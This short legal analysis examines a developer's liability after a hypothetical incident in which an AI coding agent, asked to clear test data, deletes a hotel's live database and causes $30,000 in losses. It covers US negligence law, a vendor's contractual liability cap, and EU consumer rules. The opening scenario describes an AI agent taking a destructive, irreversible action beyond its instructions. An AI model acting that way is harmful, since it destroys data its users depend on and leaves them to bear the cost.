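A freelance developer is using Claude Code on a Pro plan to build a booking system for a small hotel. She asks the agent to clear the test data. It erases the hotel's live database, which has no backup, and re-entering the bookings from emails and paper costs $30,000.

If Anthropic's terms are enforceable, she can recover $120 at most and perhaps nothing. In the United States, her best chance would be to show gross negligence, which is more than ordinary carelessness. The California Supreme Court has held that people generally can't release others from liability for it in advance, which could matter for OpenAI's customers because OpenAI's terms apply California law. Gross negligence would be hard to prove unless the vendor had ignored repeated reports of the same failure. Many American courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss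 between parties to a contract, and it is unsettled whether lost data count as damaged property.

She would also have to explain the missing backup, and a court comparing the two sides' fault could assign much of it to her.

If she were in Europe, the law would give her only limited help. The 1993 directive defines a consumer as someone acting outside her trade or profession. She was at work, so it doesn't protect her, even though Anthropic calls the contract for her plan "Consumer Terms". The new product liability rules don't help either, since the hotel used the bookings for its business. Some national laws go further. German courts, for example, can strike down unfair standard terms between businesses.

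Meanwhile, the hotel will seek the $30,000 from her. It never accepted Anthropic's terms, so the $120 cap doesn't limit what it can claim from her. She can't defend herself by blaming the agent, just as Air Canada couldn't by blaming its chatbot. Only a limit in her contract with the hotel, or insurance that covers the work, would reduce what she has to pay. If the hotel sued Anthropic instead and won, Anthropic could invoke the indemnity and ask her to pay.
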